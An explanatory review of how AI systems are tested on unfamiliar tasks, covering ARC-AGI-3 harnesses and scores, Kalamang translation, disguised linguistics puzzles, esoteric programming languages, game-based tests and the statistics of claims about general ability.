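Other teams went beyond general settings and wrote software to guide a model through the public games. The early harness in *ARC-AGI-3* raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but did not help it on another. In May, ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, an agent program, and gave it memory and tools for running code. Even with these, it scored only 5.2%, at a cost of $2,912, according to *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*.

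Much better results had appeared by July. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, presents Schema, a harness that has a model treat each game as a physics problem. The model first decides which parts of the screen are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes a program that predicts how the game changes after each move, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan. When a prediction fails, the model revises the program.

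Schema scored 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 98.98% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. For both figures, if Schema scored below 80 on a game, the team ran it again with a stronger model or a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. This can raise the average even when the second system is no better than the first. For example, an agent that is equally likely to score 60 or 100 on each game averages 80, but its average rises to 90 if the team reruns each 60 once and keeps the better score.

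*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, because it reports two models in one harness. The harness, NOOA, scored 50.2% with GPT-5.5 and 85.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol. An earlier NVIDIA system, DreamTeam, used six specialised agents with 1,821 lines of instructions and a 4,690-line program for checking predictions against past moves. NOOA replaced them with a single agent and a 50-line guide. The agent has to state a prediction with every batch of moves, so each batch also tests a prediction.

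A third approach needs no explicit model of the game. NVIDIA connected Claude Opus 5 to AVO, an agent it developed to speed up software for graphics processors. AVO has a lasting memory and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. It finished all 183 public levels in 6,624 moves and scored 100%. VISTA, a harness that supplied parts of AVO's interface, needed 7,542 moves with the same model. NVIDIA warns that the two systems differ in too many ways to attribute the reduction to any one feature.

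All the scores in this table are for the public games.

| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's official harness | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's two settings | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | NOOA | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | NOOA | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Schema | 95.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Schema | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | AVO | 100% |

The public set is a weak test of such harnesses, because their designers can play the games, read the replays and adjust the software until it works. ARC Prize posted an entry, the "Human Intelligence Harness", that had as much human insight as possible built in and scored 95.3%. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) acknowledges that only the private games can show whether its tools work generally or are fitted to the public ones. According to ARC Prize, one prize-winner in the contest's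 June round found that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard rank.

Harnesses also differ in cost. The makers of Strands Agents, a kit for building agents, store the whole history in an outside log and have the model retrieve only the parts it needs. They cite research in which Schema and a similar harness used 4.2 to 5.8 times as many billed tokens as this method, for similar scores. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won the contest's top paper prize for a related idea, in which a model uses code to search its complete history.

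### How GPT-6 Astra played

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games without a harness written for ARC-AGI-3. According to ARC Prize, it turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the situation and plan moves. Schema's designers had built a similar procedure into their software, but Astra adopted one without being told to. Astra wrote its rules in text, while Schema runs its rules as a program.

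In the May failures, by contrast, Opus 4.7 had identified that one key turned the bucket and another dipped it, but it had no rule connecting these facts to the goal. A written rule states that connection, and the model can use it again in the next level.

In the adapter run at maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. Buntz says this counts only completed levels, and that Astra used 51.7% fewer moves per level on average, far more than the saving of about 7% at which a level's score stops rising.

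ARC Prize tested Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it replies.

| Effort | Standard: score | Adapter: score | Standard: cost | Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

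Raising the effort level helped Astra a great deal in the Standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. It also lowered the cost, because Astra finished games in fewer moves. TNW reports that on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times as fast.

With effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points above its best Standard result. This suggests that retained private reasoning doesn't explain the whole gain, since a model in that setting presumably produces little or none. The rest of the conversation, including any rules Astra wrote in its visible replies, may matter more. One run with only compaction and another with only retained reasoning would settle the question.

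The one-point differences between adapter runs probably mean little, but they affected the headline score. TNW found that OpenAI's draft announcement gave 98.6%, the result at maximum effort, while the published version gave 99.99%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* now gives 99.9%, the best result of the runs.

### The dispute over what a harness may do

ARC Prize chose a plain harness to expose weaknesses in the models and make comparisons between companies fair. OpenAI objected that such a test measures the harness's settings as well as the model, and that developers who build products don't use those settings. The company recommends testing models the way people use them.

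The common harness may have put OpenAI at a disadvantage. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute about whether ARC Prize used an older type of OpenAI interface, without features that Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, part of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% and Claude Opus 5's 30.2% came from the interface. But the headline's claim doesn't follow from the figures, because OpenAI's 38.3% is for the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% is for the semi-private ones. Sol had scored almost twice as much on the public games as on the semi-private ones in the same harness.

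Chollet responded that he rejects harnesses that developers made to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that a company did not develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. He conceded that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue". ARC Prize has since decided to publish both results side by side.

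This rule clearly allows OpenAI's two settings and excludes Schema. AVO is harder to classify because its memory and supervisor came from work on graphics processors, but NVIDIA took parts of its game interface from a harness for ARC-AGI-3. Even an instruction to write down rules and test them, which contains no fact about any game, gives models part of a method that the Foundation wanted them to work out for themselves.

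### The offline contest

The annual contest allows custom harnesses but requires systems to run offline, which excludes the large commercial models. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest in December with a score of 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

Tufa Labs had also won the June round, with a system called The Duck. It used a small open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, which played by writing and running Python code. The harness dropped the oldest messages to make room for new ones. The team found that its hand-designed tools made the model play worse, and attributed its gains to better models and to showing them the screen as an image.

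Frieder's system preserved more information, because its agents test guesses about a game with short batches of moves, then save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files that remain available when the conversation gets too long. It scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard within nine hours on a single graphics card. Tufa Labs won the prize with a lower score, so the prize can't have been based on that leaderboard.

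These results considerably narrow the gap between open and closed models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model that scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, scored only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's list. With the right software and training, modest-sized systems can evidently do much better than that.

### Better models, restored memory or practice

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra show roughly how much of the rise came from better models and how much from memory. Keeping reasoning and condensing history added 25 points for Sol and 37 for Astra. Replacing Sol with Astra added 55 points in the Standard harness. With memory restored for both models, it added about 62, but that compares Sol's score on the public games with Astra's on the semi-private ones. Sol did worse on the semi-private games, so comparing both models on the same games would probably show a larger gain.

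On this evidence, TNW's headline is overstated. The harness raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%, but Sol had scored 38.3% with similar settings five weeks earlier. The model also mattered in NVIDIA's comparison, where replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness added 35 points. This division between harness and model gains is approximate, because OpenAI's July account of the official harness differs slightly from ARC Prize's September description of the Standard harness, and any change between them would be counted as model progress.

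The better models may have had more practice at this kind of game. Developers had months to generate practice games with the published engine and train on them. Chollet and colleagues had already found signs that training data covered the puzzle format of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. For one of the ARC-AGI-3 entries, Frieder used reinforcement learning on recordings of the contest agents, though not on the test games themselves. Nobody outside the large companies knows whether they did something similar.

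Practice cannot explain the difference between Astra's two scores, because the same model, with the same training, produced both. It could explain part of the 55-point rise in the Standard harness. It might also partly explain why Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3 and Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55%, although their ARC-AGI-2 scores are within about two points of each other. Differences in harness, or general training on long, multi-step tasks, could have the same effect.

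Some evidence suggests that models could play unfamiliar games before the official scores rose. Gemini 3.1 Pro had finished the text versions of five public games in *DiG-bench*. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. However, Sol may well have known the first Slay the Spire from its training, which could have helped it play the sequel.

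The hidden games limit how much a model can gain from practice, but they share the public games' format. If Astra played equally well in new games with a different display and controls, practice on the ARC format would be an unlikely explanation for its high scores. A sharp drop in performance would be harder to interpret, because the model might be struggling to read the new display.

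## Rare languages, obscure programming languages and new games

Test designers can also avoid training-data coverage by setting tasks in a language that few people have written about, or by building games that nobody has played. A low score on such a test may mean that the model reasons badly, or only that it has trouble with the unfamiliar notation. One way to tell is to give the model and people the same task in a familiar and an unfamiliar form, and compare how much their scores drop.

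### Learning Kalamang from one grammar book

Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB), which Tanzer and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests how well a language model translates between English and Kalamang. The model's prompt contains a grammar book, a word list and 375 pairs of translated sentences, according to *Cartridges* (2025). If the model has never seen Kalamang, it has to learn how to translate it from these materials.

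In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2025) investigated which part of the book helps. They expected models not to know Kalamang, which has about 200 speakers and had no published grammar until 2022. They separated the book's translated examples from its explanations of grammar and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored the translations from 0 to 100 with chrF++, which measures how many short runs of letters and words a translation shares with a reference translation.

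| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples take up less than a fifth of the book but account for most of its benefit. Adding the explanations made no real difference to translation into English. Translation into Kalamang scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book than with the examples alone, but adding word-by-word translations to the examples raised their score to 33.7 and closed most of that gap. A small translation model trained only on the example sentences scored within 0.2 points of Gemini given the whole book.

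A good MTOB score therefore doesn't require learning grammar from a description. A poor score is also hard to interpret, because the grammar book is written for linguists rather than learners. The way it presents information evidently caused some of Gemini's difficulty. When Aycock and colleagues replaced the book with a standardised list of grammatical features, Gemini became up to 8% better at telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones.

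Aycock and colleagues also criticise the original test for having only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction. The human baseline came from someone who was not fluent and may have learned from the test sentences.

Researchers still use MTOB. *SIEVE* (2026) uses it to evaluate a training method and withholds sample questions to prevent leaks. But a recent model could have trained on the grammar book itself, which would undermine the test even if the questions stayed secret. A simple check is to run each model without the book, as in the first row of the table, because a high score would show that the model already knew some Kalamang.

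### Rewriting the spelling of a puzzle

In linguistics olympiads, school students compete to work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. *LINGOLY* (Bean, Hellsten and colleagues, 2024) turned such puzzles into a test covering more than 90 languages, most of them rare. Training data can still contain some information about these languages, so *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also changed the spelling in its puzzles.

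One of their puzzles involves the Turkish suffix that means "without". Its form depends on the last vowel of the word. It is *-siz* after e or i, *-suz* after o or u, *-süz* after ö or ü, and *-sız* after a or ı. The following puzzle, invented for illustration, uses the same rule.

| Meaning | Turkish | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| house, without a house | ev, evsiz | og, ogtum |
| salt, without salt | tuz, tuzsuz | kım, kımtım |
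| money, without money | para, parasız | lödö, lödötüm |
| sound, without sound | ses, ? | tot, ? |

The rewriting replaces each letter with the same substitute throughout. For example, s becomes t, z becomes m, and the vowels e and i become o and u. In the Turkish version, the solver notices that *ses* has the same vowel as *ev* and answers *sessiz*. In the rewritten version, *tot* has the same vowel as *og*, so the answer is *tottum*. The reasoning is the same, but a model that knows Turkish can answer the Turkish version without looking at the examples.

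The suffix follows its pattern because speakers form the vowels in each of the four pairs, such as e and i, with similar lip and tongue positions. Swapping letters at random could spoil the puzzle, so Khouja and colleagues moved vowels only in pairs. They wrote separate rules for each of 82 puzzles, and two medallists from the international olympiad checked a sample to confirm that the same reasoning still worked. With up to six rewritten versions of each puzzle, the test has 6,995 questions.

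The best models scored about 59% on the original puzzles and at most 48% on the rewritten ones. GPT-5, which had the highest score on the rewritten puzzles, got only about 31% on the hardest level. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

Khouja and colleagues tested how much the strange spelling itself matters by randomly giving 172 people either original or rewritten versions of six fairly easy puzzles. People performed 5.7% worse on the rewritten versions. If that figure is in percentage points, unfamiliar spelling could explain about half of the models' 11-point drop, and knowledge of the real languages could explain the rest. This estimate is rough because the people attempted only a small, easy part of the test.

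A second control removed the information needed to solve the puzzles. On questions that are hard to guess, GPT-4o still got about 7% right in the original spelling, but only about 1% in the rewritten one. For example, it could translate "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh from memory. The scores for the original spelling therefore included some answers that required no reasoning about the puzzle. The gap between versions also appeared on 2025 olympiad puzzles that had not yet been published, so contamination can't fully explain it.

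### Disguises that change the task

A paired comparison works only if the disguise leaves the difficulty of the reasoning unchanged. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) reports average drops of 41% to 49% when logic questions were disguised. In one example, the planets Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn stand for 2, 4, 6 and 8. A solver has to translate the planets back into numbers before looking for a pattern, and can make mistakes in this extra step. Two computer science students checked that the questions were valid, but measuring how much harder the disguise makes them would require giving both versions to people under the same conditions.

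Renaming terms without adding a step to the task seems to lower scores much less. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) had models read the formal rules of 35 games and work out the state of play several steps later. Scores fell only mildly when the terms in the rules no longer had their usual names.

Among the new names, random strings of letters hurt performance least and ordinary dictionary words hurt it most, apparently because the words' meanings conflicted with their roles in the game. The Turkish example has a similar flaw, since *tot* is also an English word. A model that makes mistakes with such a word may still be able to follow the rules when the names aren't misleading.

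### The same 80 problems in Python and Brainfuck

Programming languages allow a cleaner comparison, because a computer can check whether a program works, whatever language it is written in. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) has 80 short problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. Models had to solve them in five esoteric languages, which programmers invented as jokes or intellectual challenges. The prompt included documentation for the language, and a solution counted only if it passed all six test cases.

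GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. The table shows how much worse the best result was in each esoteric language, and how many public GitHub repositories are labeled with that language. Python has 684,596 such repositories.

| Language | What a program looks like | Collections | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight symbols that control a tape of numbers | 2,028 | 6.2% |
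| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | A grid of symbols, read in four directions | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Functions applied to other functions, without variables | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | The script of a play | 11 | 2.5% |

Models solved problems only in the easiest of four groups. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 points on average. Models scored best when they could see how their programs had failed and revise them up to five times.

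Even adding two numbers is hard in Brainfuck, which the AIQ test calls BF. The program `,>,[<+>-]<.` reads two characters, adds their codes and prints the character with the resulting code. Given the input "5 7", it reads the 5 and the space, whose codes are 53 and 32, and prints character 85, the letter U. A correct program has to skip the space, convert digits to numbers, handle minus signs and convert the answer back to digits, nearly all of which Python does automatically.

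The types of error help show whether a model struggled with the notation or with the problem itself. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of GPT-5.4's programs were valid code, and many ran but gave the wrong output. In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of its programs could not start. When asked for Whitespace programs, models typically added visible characters despite explicit instructions not to. A score of zero on Whitespace is therefore almost no evidence about whether a model could plan the program, because the code failed before its logic could be tested.

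Sharma and Chopra attribute the collapse mainly to scarce training data. They argue that difficulty alone is unlikely to explain scores this low, because AI systems can solve olympiad mathematics. But skill at mathematics doesn't show that writing Brainfuck is easy, and the Python versions don't control for the difficulty of the languages, only for that of the problems. The scores also don't follow the amount of public code, since Befunge-98 had the best result although Brainfuck has about 24 times as many code collections.

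One of the researchers solved most of the problems using only the documentation and software for running the programs, so the tasks are possible, but without a human baseline it is unclear how hard they are. Sharma and Chopra suggest a better control, which is to invent a small language and vary how much of it a model sees in training while keeping the complexity of its syntax constant. If scores rose with exposure, scarcity would be the likely cause of low scores.

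### What changed when models could use tools

The low scores lasted only a few months. The EsoLang-Bench project page reports that OpenAI's Codex reached 13.8% on Brainfuck with access to tools. In June, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) reported much higher scores on four of the languages. The study left out Unlambda because Unlambda programs ran too slowly.

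Each agent could save files, run its programs any number of times and submit up to three answers per problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Agent | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 100 | 87.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0 | 80.0 | 100 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.3 | 13.8 | 88.8 | 21.3 |
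| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 81.3 | 7.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 31.3 | 2.5 |

GPT-5.4 solved no Whitespace problems in the first study and all of them in the second. Both studies used the same model, so additional training can't explain the difference. The model scored zero in the first study because of the test conditions, not because it lacked the necessary reasoning.

The strongest agents often used Python programs to generate the Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code instead of writing it directly, a technique called metaprogramming. When Claude Opus 4.6 tried to add two numbers in Brainfuck, its handwritten program of 1,884 characters failed. It then wrote a generator in Python, which produced a working program of 24,500 characters. In Python, the agent could name the tape cells and reuse arithmetic code, so it no longer had to track every position itself.

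When Sharma and colleagues banned such generators, Opus fell from 64 solved Brainfuck problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 fell from 79 to 29. The agents could write some Brainfuck directly, and did so much better than in the first study, but most of their main score depended on turning the task into one they could already do. Generators written in JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well in most cases, so Python was not essential.

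This strategy relies on heavy training-data coverage of ordinary programming, but it is also a real form of adaptation that an experienced human programmer might use. Whether it should count depends on what the test is for. Someone who wants to know whether an agent can work with a company's private programming language would allow it, while someone studying how models learn new notation would have to ban it.

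A further experiment examined why weaker agents failed. Written advice to use generators hardly helped them. When they also received a small library of working helper code, without any solutions, Sonnet 4.6 solved 64 Brainfuck problems instead of 12, GPT-5.4 mini 53 instead of 5, and Haiku 4.5 only 7 instead of 4. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini apparently had trouble building the tools, and Haiku couldn't use them even when they were supplied.

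GPT-5.4 averages 99.7% on the four-language version, which can no longer separate the best agents. That version may also become easier to train for. Sharma and Chopra argue that developers have no economic reason to train models on esoteric languages. Developers do have reasons to improve their models at rare languages that businesses use. In October, OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* described progress in COBOL, which many banks depend on. A high score on a well-known benchmark is also valuable to developers, who could use programs like those the agents wrote to generate Brainfuck exercises in bulk. Sharma and Chopra plan to add private problems every six months and may add new languages.

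### Turning popular games into a test

Another way to avoid training-data coverage is to use newly made games. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) proposed using them to test how efficiently a system forms a world model, an internal model of how its surroundings work. A player of a new game has to find out what objects do and revise mistaken ideas, as in ARC-AGI-3.

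Inventing good games by hand is slow, so Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted existing ones in *AI GameStore*. They argued that games people design for each other exercise a wide range of human abilities. They started with about 7,500 entries from Apple's App Store charts in 15 countries, plus popular independent games from Steam, a computer-game shop. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then selected games that could be played within a few minutes, scored numerically and learned without specialist knowledge.

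Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a simplified version of each of the 100 chosen games. Automated tests checked for bugs, and one of the researchers played each game and described any problems for the model to fix. Making a game took 4.7 rounds on average and about half an hour. People who compared video clips of the copies and the originals rated the similarity of their mechanics at 85.6 out of 100, compared with 16.8 for unrelated games. The researchers published ten games and kept 90 private.

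Each of the 106 people recruited played ten games for two minutes apiece. Seven models played the same games, which paused after every second of play to give the models time to process each step. At each pause, a model received a description of the game, recent screenshots and its own notes, then generated its moves for the next second.

The score for one game is

score = 100 × model's points / median human points

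with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 10,000. The overall result is the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores from all *n* games and takes the *n*th root. GPT-5.2 came first with about 8, while a typical person would get about 100.

GPT-5.2 may have played some games at well above 8% of the human level, because complete failures sharply lower a geometric mean. A model that matched the median person on half the games and got the minimum score of 1 on the rest would score only 10, the square root of 100 × 1. Models made almost no progress on 30% to 40% of the games. If 35% of GPT-5.2's scores were at the minimum, the others would have a geometric mean of about 26.

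Slow reactions are not the main cause of the low scores, even though a model had to commit to a full second of moves at a time. Ying and colleagues found that models did about as badly on games that need little timing or coordination, such as puzzles and turn-based strategy games.

That check doesn't rule out trouble reading the screen. *DiG-bench* found that a model could finish text versions of ARC-AGI-3 games after scoring very poorly on the originals. Text versions of the GameStore's turn-based games would show whether models had a similar problem here.

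Ying and colleagues found that models struggled most with games requiring memory, planning or learning a world model. Few of the games require much of these abilities, so the comparison depends on a small part of the collection. On a scale from 0 to 5, the games' average rating was 0.2 for memory and 0.52 for world-model learning. Players also receive a description of each game, so most of the collection tests how well they play more than how well they discover rules, which was the aim of the 2025 proposal.

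The scores are also old for this field. GPT-5.2 came out before the models that did well on ARC-AGI-3, and those models might also do much better on these games.

Keeping 90 games private prevents developers from training on those exact versions, but they are based on some of the most popular games in the world. Models' training data probably includes text about many of the originals, and some of the human players had probably played them. New variants could reduce the advantage this gives both models and people. In a trial, two students proposed changes to 30 of the games, and a language model programmed the changes. In one game, a mouse collects cheese while a cat walks back and forth on a platform. In the new version, the cat chases the mouse whenever the mouse is in sight.

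Such pairs could show how much players rely on familiar rules, but Ying and colleagues did not test models on the variants. The chasing cat also makes the game harder, so a lower score wouldn't necessarily mean that a model had relied on familiar rules. People would have to play both versions for comparison. If people's average fell from 100 points to 80 and a model's fell from 50 to 20, the model would have kept 40% of its score, compared with 80% for people, which would suggest that the new rules were especially hard for the model.

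## What success on unseen tasks shows about other tasks

People care about tests that involve recolouring grids or writing Brainfuck mainly because an AI system that copes with unfamiliar test tasks might also cope with unfamiliar problems elsewhere. How well a score supports that conclusion depends partly on where the tasks come from, what the testers hide and how they score the answers.

| Test | Source of tasks | Hidden part | What counts | Who or what sets the standard | Highest score | How coverage could enter |
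|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient | Random BF programs | Only which programs the sample contains | Average reward | The choice of language and filters | Below 100, exact value unknown | Training or tuning on the public generator |
| C-test | Letter sequences of calculated difficulty | The items, if testers keep them secret | Correct next letters | A complexity formula | All items correct | Built-in rules for common sequences |
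| Lambda One | Small random environments | Layout of each exercise | Average reward | Random play, set at zero | 1 | Settings tuned on similar environments |
| Pereyda and Holder's AIQ | Existing tests | Changes to CartPole3D, until publication | Performance weighted by complexity and variety | A pool of small networks | Depends on the suite | Training on open-source domains |
| AIQ Benchmark | Items modelled on a clinical IQ test | New items in familiar formats | Correct answers | Answer key | 100% | Generated exercises, known vocabulary |
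| SuperARC | Generated binary sequences | Newly generated sequences | Correct, compact formulas | The researchers' complexity estimate | 1 | Training on most short sequences |
| ARC-AGI-1 and 2 | Hand-made grid puzzles | Private puzzles | Exact output grids | Designers' answers | 100% | Generated puzzles in the public style |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Hand-made games | 110 of 135 games | Levels finished and moves used | Median person who finished the level | 100% | Practice games made with the public engine |
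| MTOB | A grammar book and translated sentences | Little, since the test relies on rarity | Overlap with a reference translation | Reference translations | 100 | Training on the grammar book |
| LingOly-TOO | Olympiad puzzles | The original spelling | Correct answers | Answer key | 100% | Knowledge of the real language |
| EsoLang-Bench | Short problems in esoteric languages | Private problems, planned | Programs that pass every test case | Test cases | 100% | Generated exercises, skill in Python |
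| AI GameStore | Simplified copies of popular games | 90 of 100 games | Points | Median of the human players | 10,000, where 100 is the median person | Text about the original games |

### Random tasks or meaningful ones

Testers can generate as many random programs as they want, and Legg and Veness ran most of their agents on 10,000. If an agent's scores have a standard deviation of 30 points across programs, its average over 10,000 programs has a standard error of 0.3 points. The same standard deviation across ARC-AGI-3's 55 semi-private games would give a standard error of about 4 points.

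Even a standard error of 4 points would be too low if the games share ideas. Suppose they use 11 ideas, with five games for each, and an agent that understands an idea solves all five. The 55 games then contain only as much information as 11 independent ones, and the standard error is about 9 points. Vakde notes that ARC-AGI-1's puzzles share concepts in this way.

A precise score is of little use if the tasks are irrelevant. AIQ precisely estimates how well an agent does on short BF programs, some of which give random rewards. ARC-AGI-3's games require exploration and planning, which people also need in daily life, but a designer has to spend time making each game.

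AI GameStore bases its games on ones that people choose to play, selected by rules that other researchers could reuse, but the popularity of the originals increases the risk of training-data coverage.

### From a score to a claim about general ability

Anyone who treats a high score as evidence of general ability relies on four claims:

1. The system solved the test tasks.
2. It had to adapt, because its training had not covered them.
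3. It would do about as well on other tasks of the same kind.
4. It would also do well on tasks of other kinds.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, calls an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones a projection. Projectibility concerns whether the evidence justifies a particular projection. It has to be judged for each inference rather than for the test as a whole, because the same score may justify a claim about more puzzles in the same format but not a claim about legal work.

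Reynolds asks evaluators who project from a test result to another situation to describe both situations in five respects: the system, the rule for selecting tasks, the working conditions, the measure of success and the period. For GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, these are the model with OpenAI's context features, the Foundation's semi-private games, turn-based play, moves compared with a human median, and September 2026. A claim that next year an office assistant built on Astra will learn a company's software as fast as a new employee describes a situation that differs in all five. The claim may be true, but the 99.9% is weak evidence for it.

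### New to people, or new to the model?

Designers can judge novelty only against what they can see, such as existing games, other test items and public text. A puzzle that looks strange to a person may be routine for a model trained on millions of generated puzzles.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* proposes a test of generalisation. Researchers would find an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual, then check whether models rank the same way on it as on other benchmarks. But nobody outside the AI companies knows what is unusual for a model. The post also suggests that benchmarks may attract more attention when the best models do badly on them. If so, well-known tests of novel tasks will overstate how often models fail, because tests that models passed immediately were less likely to become well known.

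Developers could reduce this uncertainty without publishing their training data by letting an outside auditor search it for tasks that need the same solutions as the test items. Spiesberger and colleagues did this kind of search on Olmo 3's public data. Finding none would not prove that the test items were new, since similarity is a matter of degree, but it would be better evidence than the test designers' impression.

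### What population do the tasks represent?

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define a model's generality as its expected performance over a population of tasks:

E_G(M) = E[f_M(t)], with t drawn from Q

Here f_M(t) is model M's performance on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q gives the probability of each task. A test score estimates the average of f_M(t) over Q only if the testers drew their tasks from Q. A score on hand-picked puzzles doesn't estimate performance on a wider population of tasks unless the testers can show that their choices resemble random draws.

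The number of different tasks also matters more than the number of questions. If a test has n tasks with m questions each, the squared standard error is

σ²/n + τ²/(nm)

where σ is the variation between tasks and τ the variation between questions within a task. Take σ as 30 points and τ as 40. Ten tasks with 1,000 questions each give a standard error of 9.5 points, while 1,000 tasks with ten questions each give 1.0. Both tests have 10,000 questions.

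In a theorem by Dhar and colleagues, the error depends only on the product nm, so these two tests would be equally precise. The theorem doesn't follow from their proof, which includes a term that shrinks only as the number of tasks grows. Their advice to test on many tasks still holds, and the corrected formula strengthens the case for it.

A test's selection rules can deliberately make its questions unrepresentative. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, excludes any question that a leading model answered correctly during screening. Riemer and Peter report that GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished exam. That score can't show how often GPT-4o fails on expert questions in general, because the screening removed many that it could answer. The exam is also weighted toward mathematics, which makes up 41% of it.

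ARC-AGI-3 included a game only if at least two members of the public finished it. A perfect score is therefore evidence that a model can solve games that some untrained people can solve within half an hour. It doesn't show how the model would do on problems that take people weeks or that almost no one can solve.

A model's average score can also stay stable while the set of tasks it solves changes. Reynolds cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In the typical comparison, the overall score moved by less than one percentage point, but scores on individual items moved by almost seven points on average, some up and some down. A stable overall score is therefore of little use to someone who needs a model to do one particular task reliably.

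### Why more subjects are not enough

One way to support a broad claim is to test many abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) bases its approach on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad and narrow abilities. Such a test covers a wider range of abilities than a collection of grid puzzles does, but the list is still finite.

Reynolds explains the difficulty with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far has been green. This fits both the theory that all emeralds are green and the theory that emeralds are green if examined before today and blue otherwise. The theories differ only about emeralds that nobody has examined yet.

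Success in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning fits both the theory that a model can do anything and the theory that it does well only on short tasks with fixed inputs and familiar formats. Adding a chemistry test in the same format wouldn't show which theory is right. Testers have to change a condition they suspect the model's success depends on, for example by making the tasks longer or letting the inputs change during them.

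ARC Prize says the games in ARC-AGI-3 have a narrow format, deterministic rules and closed-ended goals. Astra's score could therefore mean that it can learn any new environment, or only that it can learn deterministic puzzle games with a definite end. Games with chance events, opponents who adapt, or goals that the player has to choose would help to distinguish these possibilities.

### What correlations between benchmarks can show

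If models that do well on one kind of task also do well on others, that is stronger evidence of general ability than the number of subjects a test covers. Epoch AI compared models' rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median was 0.79 within the same category and 0.68 across different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

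Progress over time explains some of this agreement, as Epoch AI acknowledges, but not all of it. When Zhu predicted scores on benchmarks of professional or practical work, the models' release timing and scale explained 46% of the variation, while their average score on the other 11 benchmarks explained 77%. Those 11 included other benchmarks of practical work, so the 77% figure probably overstates how well academic tests alone would predict performance on such work.

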